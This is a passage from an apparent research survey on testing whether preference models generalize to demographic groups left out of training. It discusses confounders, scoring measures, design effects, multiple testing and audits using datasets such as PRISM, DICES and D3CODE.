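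Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain how the two causes become hard to separate when people write their own prompts. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics and receive detailed answers full of jargon, which they tend to like. Other users ask simpler questions and rarely see such answers. The data then contain many ratings of detailed answers from people who like them and very few from people who don't. Expertise is a confounder because it affects both which responses a person sees and how the person rates them.

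PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so differences between groups' ratings may partly reflect what each group asked about. Kirk and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 answers those questions poorly, so men seem to like GPT-4 less. They also tested how well gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion predicted the topic of a participant's opening prompt. About 11% of the associations were significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Their balanced subset includes equal numbers of free, values-based and controversial conversations from each of 1,246 participants. This removes one source of imbalance, but participants still chose their own topics.

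Differences in the questions that groups ask affect a held-out-group gap on PRISM less than they affect a comparison between groups, because the models trained with and without group D are tested on the same prompts. If D asks unusually hard questions, both models score lower. But the model trained with D's data was also trained on more questions like D's, so its advantage may come from the topics rather than from D's tastes.

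Researchers can solve this by having members of D and other people judge the same pairs of responses. They can then give both models identical training pairs and change only whose choices the models learn from, so any gap comes from the choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that people still differ when prompts are assigned at random, and a leave-one-group-out test is meant to find those differences. Kirk and colleagues report that such differences persist within PRISM's small clusters of nearly identical prompts, so topic can't be the whole explanation there.

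Researchers could measure both causes with a third training set. They would ask people outside D to rate the pairs that D's members rated, then train a model on those ratings instead of D's. Suppose this model predicts 68% of the test raters' choices, compared with 70% for the model trained on D's own ratings and 66% for the model trained without D. Adding D's pairs then closes half of the 4-point gap, and using D's own ratings closes the other half. PRISM's pairs are public, so someone could collect the extra ratings without repeating the original study.

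Without new ratings, researchers can reweight the data they have. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for explaining why a model is less accurate on a new population. For example, a model trained in West Virginia predicts employment status with 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. The method divides this drop between a change in the inputs (covariate shift) and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes (outcome shift). The two can only be separated on inputs that occur in both places, so the method estimates accuracy on a shared set of typical inputs.

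To apply this to raters, researchers would train a classifier to predict whether a prompt and its responses came from D or from someone else, using equal numbers of each. Each comparison gets a weight equal to the classifier's probability for the source it did not come from. If the classifier gives a comparison from D a 90% probability of being from D, its weight is 0.1. If both sources are equally likely, its weight is 0.5. This concentrates both samples on the questions that both kinds of people ask.

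| Questions | Whose choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual questions of people outside D | New raters outside D | 72% |
| Shared questions | New raters outside D | 71% |
| Shared questions | D | 68% |
| D's usual questions | D | 66% |

Of the 6-point drop from top to bottom, 1 point arises because the shared questions are slightly harder than the ones people outside D usually ask, and 2 points because D also asks questions that other people rarely ask. The remaining 3 points, between the second and third rows, come from the choices people make on similar questions. D's majority could have different tastes, or D's members could disagree more with one another. Ruling out the second explanation requires the ceiling on the shared questions or a second model trained with D.

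Reweighting is cheaper than collecting shared ratings, but it is less reliable for text. A classifier might recognize British raters by their spelling of "colour" and leave almost nothing to compare, even though spelling doesn't affect which answer a person prefers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest comparing texts by underlying features, such as topic and tone, instead of exact words. Even then, some features always occur together. If only professional questions receive formal answers, no weighting can show whether people like the formality or the content.

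An average over the whole group can also hide a problem in part of it. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends the decomposition to subgroups. Before the analysis starts, an expert sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum loss worth reporting. Without these limits, a search through many subgroups would probably find a large loss by chance.

### Other differences between groups that are not preferences

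Holding out a country can also remove its language from the training data, as with Brazil and Portuguese in Community Alignment. In such cases, it would help to include raters from other countries who speak that language in both training sets. Translating the prompts is a weaker solution. Wu and Bodhwani warn that translation and the way a survey is conducted can both produce apparent differences between countries.

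In PRISM's later turns, both answers come from a single model, so they are more alike than the opening answers and receive closer scores. Conversations varied in length, so a group with longer conversations would contribute more of these difficult pairs. Using only opening turns would remove this difference between groups, but it would also discard much of the data.

Rating interfaces can create differences of their own. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores like PRISM's are less comparable between people than rankings are. Some people use the whole scale while others stay near the middle. Kirk and colleagues used a tie threshold of 5 points on the 100-point scale when they ranked the models. If researchers apply a similar rule when they turn scores into preference pairs, a group that uses the slider cautiously will lose more of its comparisons than others and keep only its clearest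 preferences. Every group should therefore use the same interface and tie rule, and reports should state how many pairs the rule removed from each group. Response positions should be random, since some raters may favor the response on the left.

A more speculative confound is the raters' temporary state. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that stress or fatigue could change which responses people reward. It reports no measured effect, and it notes that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with much less from preference ranking. If raters' states varied independently around a stable preference, their effects would mostly average out. But if all of D's raters worked through a distressing batch of material in the same week, their preferences could all shift in the same direction, and the shift could look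 like a trait of the group. Spreading each group's sessions over several weeks and recording when they took place would be a simple precaution.

Unequal numbers of ratings per item have a better-documented effect. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 language models rate the politeness, intimacy or offensiveness of texts on a five-point scale. They used a similarity score from 0 to 1 to compare the probabilities that a model gave to the five ratings with the ratings that each demographic group had given. The models seemed to match White raters better than Black raters, by an average of 0.089 for base models (which have not been trained to follow instructions) and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones.

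Part of this came from how many people had rated each text. Many texts had only one Black or one Asian rater. Five ratings usually spread over several points on the scale, so a model that also spreads its probabilities will overlap with them more than with a single rating. To remove this advantage for groups with more raters, Occhipinti and colleagues kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text, recalculated the gaps, and averaged the results over 20 random draws. The base models' gaps shrank substantially and a few changed sign, so most of their apparent bias came from the rating counts. The instruction-tuned models' gaps shrank too, but every one of these models still matched White raters better than Black raters.

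The study trained no preference model and held no group out, but the same problem arises when researchers score a preference model against a group's majority vote. Suppose 80% of a group prefers option A in every pair, and the model always picks A. If one member judges each pair, the model is right 80% of the time. If five members judge each pair and the majority counts as correct, it is right 94% of the time. The model's accuracy would then differ by 14 points between two groups with identical tastes, only because one had more raters per pair. Scoring the model on individual choices avoids this, as long as no single rater supplies so many that the group's result mostly reflects one person.

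## Scoring the held-out group and estimating the error

Suppose that on every pair in a test, 90% of the people in the training data prefer response A to response B, but only 60% of group D do. A preference model trained without D predicts a 90% chance that a rater prefers A. Since most of D also prefers A, the model correctly predicts 60% of D's choices, which is the highest accuracy possible for that group. Leaving D out therefore doesn't lower accuracy, but it leads the model to estimate the share of D that prefers A at 90% instead of 60%.

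Log loss, the average of the penalty −ln(p) that training is designed to minimize, does reflect the error. The table compares this model with two others on the same pairs.

| Predicted chance that a member of D prefers A | Accuracy on D | Log loss on D | Distance from the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.98 | 30 points |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 | 0 points |
| 45% | 40% | 0.72 | 15 points |

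A model that gave both responses a 50% chance would have a log loss of 0.69, so by this measure the first model is worse than a coin flip. It is also worse than the third model, which always gives a higher probability to the wrong response but never with high confidence. Which score matters more depends on how developers use the preference model. If they only need it to pick the better of two responses, accuracy is enough. In RLHF the size of the score difference also matters, because the algorithm balances it against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A preference model that exaggerates how much D likes A will therefore push the language model toward A more than D's preferences justify.

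Log loss rises both when a model ranks responses wrongly and when it is overconfident. A calibration check isolates the overconfidence. Researchers take all the pairs on which the model gave one response about a 90% chance, and count how often D's members chose that response. If they chose it only 60% of the time, dividing all the scores by a constant would make the predictions less confident without changing any ranking. Estimating that constant takes far fewer ratings from D than retraining does, but the same correction would make the model underconfident about everyone else. Good calibration alone doesn't show that a model can predict preferences, because a model that gives every response a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated if the order of the responses is random.

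Accuracy on distinctive pairs, where D's majority and everyone else's majority disagree, most directly shows how much leaving D out of training reduces accuracy. Suppose one pair in ten is distinctive, and the model trained without D predicts 72% of D's choices on the ordinary pairs and 30% on the distinctive ones, or 67.8% overall. If adding D to the training data raises accuracy on the distinctive pairs by 20 points, to 50%, and leaves the ordinary pairs unchanged, overall accuracy rises by only 2 points, to 69.8%.

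These pairs are hard to identify. Suppose 60% of people prefer A on a pair, both in D and outside it. If five members of D judge it, at least three of them will choose B 32% of the time, so nearly a third of such pairs will look distinctive by chance. On those pairs, a model that picks A will match only 34% of those five raters' choices, although it would match 60% of the choices of other members of D. Researchers should therefore use some of D's raters to find the distinctive pairs and different ones to score the model.

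### Individuals, groups and populations

When several members of a group have judged the same item, researchers can also compare the model's predicted share with the actual one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, show how much a model's evaluation can depend on this choice of measure. They had language models predict whether a particular person would find a text offensive, with or without a description of that person's age, gender, country or other attributes. The data came from DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN, which averaged 81, 33 and 9 raters per text, respectively. The study concerns offensiveness labels rather than choices between responses, and its main experiments hold out no group.

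Wang and colleagues treat each judgment as a sum of three parts:

judgment = item baseline + demographic deviation + personal residual

A rating of "offensive" counts as 1 and "not offensive" as 0. If 40% of all raters find a text offensive, the baseline is 0.40. If 55% of people with a certain rater's profile find it offensive, the deviation is +0.15. If this rater finds it offensive, the residual is the remaining 0.45. A description of the rater can help a model estimate the baseline and the deviation, but not the residual.

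The researchers score models on single judgments, on the average judgment of each demographic group, and on the average judgment of all raters. If the residuals are independent, with variance σ², the expected squared error on an average of n people is

expected squared error = reducible error + σ²/n

If σ² = 0.21 and demographic information cuts the reducible error from 0.03 to 0.02, the total error on single judgments falls from 0.24 to 0.23, an improvement of 4%. On averages of 30 people, it falls from 0.037 to 0.027, an improvement of 27%. The reduction is 0.01 in both cases, but it is a larger share of the total when averaging has removed most of the noise.

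For models that received only instructions, accuracy on single judgments, with offensive and inoffensive labels weighted equally, was 58.7% without demographic information and at most 58.9% with it. Squared error fell from 0.263 to about 0.23 for groups and from 0.191 to about 0.13 for the whole population. For models trained on the task, accuracy on single judgments dropped slightly, while the population error fell from 0.120 to between 0.075 and 0.095. Converting the averages back into yes-or-no verdicts removed most of the benefit.

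Some of the gain may come from averaging. A deterministic model given only the text produces the same yes or no for every rater, so its average for that text is either 0 or 1. A model given profiles can vary its answers, so its average can fall between 0 and 1, where most real averages lie. That would lower the squared error even if the answers varied for irrelevant reasons. Giving the model randomly reassigned profiles would measure this effect, much as Orlikowski and colleagues measured it for age bands in their toxicity study. The profiles seem to carry some information, because the models that reasoned about them explicitly were also better at predicting which groups rated texts as more offensive than average.

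A single demographic attribute explained at most 6.2% of the variation among people who rated the same text in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN and 1.7% in DICES. Pairs of raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups, and overall agreement was 63% to 71%.

Agreement rates are not very sensitive to group differences, so similar rates within and between groups don't show that the groups hardly differ. When two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, agreement is higher within groups than between them by the square of the difference in their shares of yes answers. If 68% of one group and 50% of the other find a text offensive, two people from the same group agree only about 3 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. That 18-point difference is large enough to matter to a developer, even though it doesn't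 help much in guessing what one person will say.

For a leave-one-group-out test, group averages address the question most directly, but they require several members of the group to have judged each pair. PRISM has one rater per pair, so predictions can only be scored against individual judgments. Population averages are less suitable because they can hide a bad result for a small group, even if a developer wants them for ranking AI systems on a leaderboard. It is best to report accuracy together with log loss or a distance between shares. When Wang and colleagues held out a few groups, accuracy was similar for familiar and unfamiliar groups, but squared error was higher for the unfamiliar ones.

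With enough choices, individual scoring can still detect a difference between models trained with and without group D. Both models are scored against the same personal residuals, so this noise does not favor either of them on average.

### What 1,500 choices are worth

Consider a held-out group of 30 raters who made 50 choices each, 1,500 in total, of which the model predicts 70%. If the choices were independent, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,500), or 1.2 points. But any model predicts some people better than others, so the results for one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies to classifiers tested on several texts from each person:

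design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

Here B is the number of choices per rater and ρ is the within-rater correlation, the share of the variation in the results that comes from differences between raters. With ρ = 0.05 and B = 50, the design effect is 3.45, so the 1,500 choices are equivalent to about 435 independent ones and the standard error rises to 2.2 points. Anglin also recommends widening the interval when there are few people. For 30 raters, this means multiplying the standard error by 2.05 instead of the usual 1.96, so the 95% interval around 70% is about ±4.5 points.

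The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and researchers should estimate it from their own data. Anglin's simulations use about 0.1, which would make the 1,500 choices equivalent to 254 independent ones and raise the standard error to 2.9 points. Even at 0.05, the correction matters for small groups in PRISM. It would raise the margin of error for the roughly 600 comparisons from its 31 Muslim participants from 4 points to more than 5.

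Asking the same people for more choices adds only a limited amount of evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that when a language model rates the same item repeatedly, its ratings are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, however many it gives. In one experiment, ten ratings were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones. By the same formula, a human rater with ρ = 0.05 can never provide more evidence than 20 independent choices would.

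| Raters | Choices per rater | Equivalent independent choices | Standard error at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 435 | 2.2 points |
| 30 | 100 | 504 | 2.0 points |
| 60 | 50 | 870 | 1.6 points |
| 60 | 25 | 682 | 1.8 points |

The last row has the same number of choices as the first, spread over twice as many raters. This gives a more precise result than having the original 30 raters each make twice as many choices.

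These figures are for the accuracy of one model. The held-out-group gap is the difference in accuracy between two models on the same choices, and it can usually be estimated more precisely because both models tend to fail on the same difficult pairs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends calculating the difference on each question first and then the standard error of the mean difference. Suppose the model trained with D is right on 70% of the 1,500 choices and the model trained without D on 66%. Treating the two results as unrelated gives a standard error of 1.7 points for the gap, before any correction for clustering. If only the first model is right on 10% of the choices and only the second on 6%, the paired calculation gives a standard error of 1.0 points.

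Clustering by rater affects the standard error here too. On reading-comprehension tests with several questions about each passage, Miller found that standard errors that account for the grouping can be more than three times as large as ones that ignore it. The simplest approach here is to calculate each rater's gap and treat the 30 gaps as the data. If they average 4 points with a standard deviation of 8, the standard error is 8/√30, about 1.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 7 points. This interval leaves out the variation between training runs, unless each rater's gap is an average over several random seeds.

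Log loss and calibration have no equally simple formula, so the usual solution is a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. The resampling has to start with people. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, 95% intervals contained the true value 91.7% of the time when the bootstrap resampled whole people, and 94.7% of the time when it then also resampled each person's texts. Both methods added one invented person with one right and one wrong prediction, which steadies the intervals in small samples. With only about three texts per person, the two-stage method made the intervals wider than necessary.

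If several raters judge the same pair, their results on that pair will also be correlated, because some pairs are hard to predict no matter who rates them. The bootstrap should then resample both raters and pairs.

### Comparing several groups

A test with five groups produces five gaps, which can be averaged. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of their average is 3/√5, or 1.3 points. With only five groups, the t multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, so the interval is ±3.7 points, and an average gap of 3 points would be compatible with no gap.

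That interval is appropriate only if the five groups represent a larger set, such as five countries chosen from all those where a company might sell its product. If the groups are the five age bands that cover all adults, there are no other bands to generalize to, and the uncertainty comes from the raters within each band and from training. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the principle that how researchers sampled the data determines how they should cluster it. It also warns that the standard formula for clustered errors understates the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 clusters. Even with 11 to 20 clusters, far more than the five countries here, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

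The five gaps also aren't independent, because any two of the models share three of their four training groups, or three quarters of their training data if the groups are equal in size. An unusual group affects the results for the other four because it is in their models' training data. The ±3.7 points is therefore a rough figure, and the true uncertainty could be larger.

Researchers often summarize differences between groups by subtracting the lowest result from the highest. This difference is biased upward because chance errors help determine which groups score highest and lowest. The next table covers the case where every group is equally predictable and each group's accuracy has a standard error of 2 points.

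| Number of groups | Average difference between highest and lowest | Difference that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 points | 5.5 points |
| 5 | 4.7 points | 7.7 points |
| 9 | 5.9 points | 8.8 points |
| 20 | 7.5 points | 10.0 points |

So nine identical groups will seem to differ by about 6 points. The bias also distorts comparisons between attributes, because a model tested on 20 countries will appear to treat people less equally than one tested on two genders, even if all the groups are the same.

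Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in all six summary measures they examined, including the variance between groups and the average distance from the mean. For the variance, they use a correction that takes one line:

true variance between groups ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error

If nine accuracies have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and each has a standard error of 2 points, the estimated true variance is 6.25 − 4 = 2.25, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard errors must account for clustering by rater, or too little sampling variance will be subtracted.

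An ordinary bootstrap makes the problem worse, because resampling adds more noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people for whom a model was exactly 80% accurate. In 1,000 repetitions, the ordinary 95% intervals for the variance between groups never included the correct answer, zero. Subtracting roughly twice the noise from each resample raised the share of intervals that included zero to 99.7%. The correction can also change practical conclusions. For a model that predicts people's incomes from US census data, the uncorrected intervals suggested that it was better at identifying high earners in some racial and age groups than in others, but the corrected intervals included zero difference.

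A permutation test does not require a formula. Researchers shuffle the group labels, as for a random-group control, and record the difference between the highest and lowest results each time. They then count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. The shuffled analyses have the same overlap in training data as the real one, so the test accounts for that overlap.

The drawback is that every model must be retrained for each shuffle, because shuffling changes who is in the training data. With nine groups and two models per group, even 19 shuffles require 342 training runs, and the smallest possible p-value is then 1/20, or 5%. Training only the last layer of the preference model would make this practical, but the result would apply to a simpler model than the one a developer would release.

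### Requiring a good result in every group

A developer may care less about the average gap than about whether the model is good enough for each group. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether an AI judge, a language model that rates content in place of people, is good enough. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items, takes three human ratings of each, and replaces one of the three with the AI's rating. It then compares agreement within the mixed panels to agreement within the all-human panels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI passes if agreement falls by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the draws. The default margin is a tenth of the humans' disagreement, so if the humans' agreement is 0.20, their disagreement is 0.80 and the margin is 0.08.

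Omar and colleagues applied the test to DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four model judges passed against the pooled raters: two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra), Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, and Gemma-3-12B, a smaller Google model with open weights. The researchers then repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13. Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra failed only with the Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6-Luna failed with them and two other groups. The judges were already trained, and nobody controlled whose ratings had influenced their training, so this was not a leave-one-group-out test.

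The pooled result can mislead. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of raters, Omar and colleagues found that an AI that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when that group was heavily outnumbered. On DICES-350, they conclude that the group tests exposed a misalignment that pooling had averaged out. The evidence for that is thin. All the failures were narrow, and a failure means only that the data didn't establish that the loss was within the margin, not that the judge is worse than a human rater. Three judges failed with the Latinx raters, but all three were tested against the same 22 people, so one odd feature of that sample could explain all three results.

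The Latinx raters also agreed with one another more than any other group did (0.25). Since the margin shrinks as agreement rises, the test was strictest for them. Agreement was below 0.20 in eight of the 13 groups, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below that level. Drawing random sets of 22 raters from the pool and counting how often the judges fail would help show whether the Latinx group is unusual.

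Running thirteen tests also creates a multiple-testing problem. If a judge has a 95% chance of passing in each group and the tests are independent, it has only a 51% chance of passing in all of them, so requiring a pass in every group fails many good judges. If researchers instead test each group for a gap at the 5% level, they have a 49% chance of finding at least one where none exists. These percentages are approximate because the DICES groups overlap, with every rater belonging to one group for each attribute. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, researchers can use a threshold of 0.05/13, or about 0.4%, for each group. This makes real gaps harder to detect, so it helps to name the few groups of greatest concern before looking at the data and to label the other comparisons exploratory.

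Stricter thresholds hurt small groups most. Ratings from a language model can be added to enlarge these groups, but Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, found that such ratings can be badly wrong for groups with few human raters. They estimated the average offensiveness rating that each age group gave to Reddit comments. For people aged 50 and over, estimates from GPT-5.2 alone were off by 25 to 28 percentage points, and telling the model to answer as a person of that age did not help. Using 200 human ratings to correct the model's estimates reduced the error to 5 or 6 points.

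Under random sampling, only about 22 of those 200 ratings came from the over-50s. Mehrotra and colleagues also tried collecting more ratings from the people whose answers the model predicted worst, which raised that number to about 26. They caution that a group can be hard to predict because its members disagree with one another, in which case extra ratings will not make individual members more predictable. This is another reason to estimate each held-out group's ceiling before deciding where to spend money on more raters.

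A gap that isn't statistically significant in a small group should not count as evidence that the model generalizes. With 30 raters in the group and a standard deviation of 8 points across their individual gaps, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the true gap is about 4 points or more. Detecting a 2-point gap with the same probability takes about 125 raters.

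## Results when the excluded raters differ by age, gender, race, religion or politics

Studies that separate raters by age, gender, race or politics have mostly used classifiers of offensive or unfair content, which predict a judgment of one text instead of a choice between two AI responses. Other studies audit finished preference models, but nobody controlled who the training raters were. Neither kind of study is a full leave-one-group-out test of a preference model, though one of the classifier studies comes close.

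### Training on one group and testing on another

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) studied what people consider fair in content moderation. They recruited 1,000 people in the US and showed each 20 pairs of social media comments. The comments in a pair were nearly identical but mentioned different groups. One pair consisted of a question about how many Muslims live in someone's town and the same question about Lutherans. Participants decided whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and not the other, and then guessed how the average American would answer.

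The researchers used the language model BERT to train a separate classifier on each demographic group's labels, and tested each classifier on every group's labels. They also trained one on everyone's labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on each of the two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. Each figure is an average over 20 random splits of the data, with a 95% margin of error between 0.8 and 2.3 points.

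| Group tested | Trained on the same group | Trained on another group | Trained on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.0% | 62.7% | 63.4% |
| Men | 59.8% | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| Non-White | 55.6% | 58.4% | 57.4% |
| White | 66.5% | 58.1% | 64.5% |
| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Democrats | 57.7% | 57.5% (Independents), 58.0% (Republicans) | 58.6% |
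| Independents | 62.2% | 63.9% (Democrats), 63.8% (Republicans) | 66.9% |
| Republicans | 58.9% | 58.8% (Democrats), 58.1% (Independents) | 60.3% |

A classifier was usually no better at predicting the group it had learned from. The clear exceptions were White raters and those under 38.

Gender, race and age have two groups each, so training on the other group means leaving the tested group out. The last column shows the accuracy when the training data includes both groups. Leaving the tested group out lowered accuracy by 6.4 points for White raters, 5.0 for under-38s, 3.1 for those aged 38 and over, and 0.7 for women. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points for men and 1.0 for non-White raters. These differences don't isolate the effect of leaving a group out, because the amount of training data also changed. White raters were two thirds of the pool and under-38s more than half, so leaving out either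 group removed most of the data.

Comparing the two classifiers' average accuracies removes most of this distortion. For race, they averaged 61.1% on their own groups and 58.3% on each other's. Both averages include each training set once and each test group once, so a larger training set or an easier test group should raise them about equally. The 2.8-point difference estimates the benefit of training on the group being tested. The same calculation gives 0.9 points for age, −0.8 for gender and −0.4 for politics. Only the figure for race is larger than its margin of error, which is about 1.3 points. That margin is too small, because the 20 splits reshuffled the same people's labels and don't measure how much the results would vary with a different sample of people.

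Differences between the test groups were larger than most of these benefits. The classifier trained on everyone scored 66.0% on raters aged 38 and over and 60.0% on younger ones, and it did 7.1 points better on White raters than on non-White ones. Lerner and colleagues checked whether disagreement within each group explained these gaps. Two labels for the same pair differed 36% of the time among raters under 38 and 12% among older raters, which fits the lower accuracy on younger raters. But the classifiers predicted White raters and women better than non-White raters and men, even though White raters and women disagreed slightly more among themselves. Part of this mismatch for race may come from how disagreement was measured, because a pair with only one label from a group counts as perfect agreement, and small groups have more such pairs.

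The labels also limit what the study can show about preferences. The researchers chose comment pairs that people disagreed about, and classifiers trained on this new data alone did no better than chance, so the researchers added an older dataset. Most of the older dataset recorded only what raters thought the average American would say. The classifiers in the table therefore predict those guesses rather than the raters' own views.

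Most people gave the same answer for themselves as they guessed for the average American, but the differences between groups depended on which question was asked. Compared with younger raters, those aged 38 and over had 0.85 times the odds of personally accepting that a moderator could treat the two comments differently, but 1.27 times the odds of expecting the average American to accept it. A classifier trained on the guesses could therefore learn an age difference opposite to the one in people's own opinions.

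*Like trainer, like bot?* (2017), an older study of toxicity labels, found even less benefit from matching the training group to the test group. Classifiers trained on men's labels identified 46% of the comments that men considered toxic and 42% of those that women did. Classifiers trained on women's labels identified 47% and 43%. Both did 4 points worse on women's labels, so the same calculation gives a benefit of zero. Women in that dataset agreed with each other slightly less than men did, which would make their labels harder to predict.

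Other early work did find that the training group mattered. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) cites a study in which classifiers had different rates of missed comments and false alarms depending on the gender, first language, age or education of the raters whose labels they were trained on. But a classifier doesn't necessarily work better for the group that labeled its training data. In Lerner's study, the classifier trained on White raters' labels predicted both groups' labels better than the one trained on non-White raters' labels.

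### Five groups held out at once

Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test with D3CODE, the dataset of offensiveness judgments from several countries. They left out one group from each of five attributes: people from Oceania, people from Brazil, people aged 50 and over, people whose gender was recorded as "Other", and people at level 8 of a ten-level scale of socioeconomic status. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the remaining raters. The model was conditioned on each rater's demographic profile and generated reasoning about how such a person might react before predicting "offensive" or "not offensive".

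| Predictions scored against | Measure | Groups seen in training | Held-out groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments | Balanced accuracy | 54.6% | 55.6% |
| | F1 | 0.349 | 0.352 |
| Group averages | Balanced accuracy | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| | F1 | 0.327 | 0.342 |
| | Squared error | 0.255 | 0.310 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.179 | 0.157 |
| Population averages | Balanced accuracy | 63.2% | 62.8% |
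| | F1 | 0.408 | 0.397 |
| | Squared error | 0.070 | 0.122 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.482 | 0.368 |

For individuals, the scores were slightly better on the held-out groups. For group averages, the yes-or-no verdicts were slightly better on the held-out groups, but the squared error and the correlation were worse. At the population level, every measure was worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model can generalize to unseen groups, but they acknowledge the gap in the continuous measures.

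The good result for individuals is weak evidence of generalization. The model's balanced accuracy was only 54.6% on the groups it had seen, less than five points above guessing, so the gap would be small even if the model were only guessing on new groups.

The squared errors are also hard to interpret, because an average of fewer people is noisier. D3CODE's test set has about 33 raters per text. Suppose 12 of them belong to a held-out group and 21 do not, and the variance of individual judgments around the expected value is 0.21. Noise would then add 0.018 to the error for held-out raters and 0.010 to the error for the others. That would explain only a small part of the 0.052 difference at the population level. If only four of the 33 belonged to a held-out group, noise would explain most of the difference. Comparing the held-out raters with random samples of the same number of familiar raters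 would show how much of the difference is due to noise.

Holding out one value per attribute can reveal a severe failure, such as a model that becomes useless for everyone over 50. But one value isn't enough to estimate the usual effect of leaving out an age band or a country, because it doesn't show how much the effect varies. The result also depends on which value is held out. Level 8 of the socioeconomic scale lies between levels the model saw in training, while people aged 50 and over are at the end of the age range, so the model has to extrapolate.

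Because one model combines all five exclusions, pooling its results makes it impossible to tell which exclusion mattered. For example, a 25-year-old woman from Brazil differs from the raters in the training data only by country, since they included other young people and other women, but her results are pooled with those of a 60-year-old from Australia. Wang and colleagues also didn't test a second model, trained with the five groups included, on the same held-out people. They therefore compared different people, who may differ in how predictable they are.

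In another experiment, they trained models on one offensiveness dataset and tested them on two others, so the raters and the texts were all new. Without demographic profiles, balanced accuracy on individuals was 57.2%, compared with 58.3% when training and testing used the same dataset. The squared error on population averages rose from 0.120 to 0.150. These losses are small given how much changed, but accuracy was again low even within the same dataset.

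Results broken down by group don't always come from a held-out test. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* reports prediction errors for many demographic groups, but the overlap between training and test raters was 40% in one of its datasets and 85% to 92% in the other four. *PAFO* (2026) trains a preference model for each group, but each minority group's model starts from one already trained on everyone's data. Testing these models on other groups wouldn't show what happens when a group is absent from training, because every model has already been trained on data from all of them.

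### Audits of finished preference models

An audit takes an existing preference model and measures how well it predicts the preferences of different groups. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested nine openly available preference models (2 to 27 billion parameters) on PRISM. For each participant, they compared every pair of responses to the same prompt and counted how often the model and the participant agreed on which was better. They then subtracted the lowest group's agreement rate from the highest group's.

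The table shows this spread for five of the nine attributes they studied. The last column is a rough estimate of what the spread would be if every group were equally predictable.

| Attribute | Number of groups | Raters in the smallest group | Spread, lowest to highest model | Average over nine models | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 7.8 to 16.1 points | 11.6 | about 13 |
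| Location | 9 | 43 | 2.7 to 8.1 | 5.9 | about 4 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 | 3.5 to 8.4 | 5.8 | about 6.5 |
| Age | 6 | 95 | 1.0 to 5.4 | 3.7 | about 2.3 |
| Gender | 3 | 20 | 0.8 to 5.6 | 2.5 | about 2.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that location, ethnicity and religion are the most critical attributes. Religion has the widest spread but also the smallest groups, including three Sikhs, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions, compared with 711 non-religious people. The estimates in the last column assume, as in the earlier examples, about 45 pairs per participant, 65% model accuracy and a within-rater correlation of 0.05. This gives a standard error of 7.3 points for the three Sikhs and 0.5 points for the non-religious group. With ten groups of such different sizes, chance alone would produce a spread of about 13 points, more than the average spread across the nine models.

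On these assumptions, only age and location show a larger average spread than chance would produce. The chance estimates in the last column depend heavily on the assumed correlation. If all participants were equally easy to predict, those estimates would be 44% lower, and the average spread for every attribute would exceed them. A permutation test would avoid the assumption and add little computation to an audit, because no model has to be retrained.

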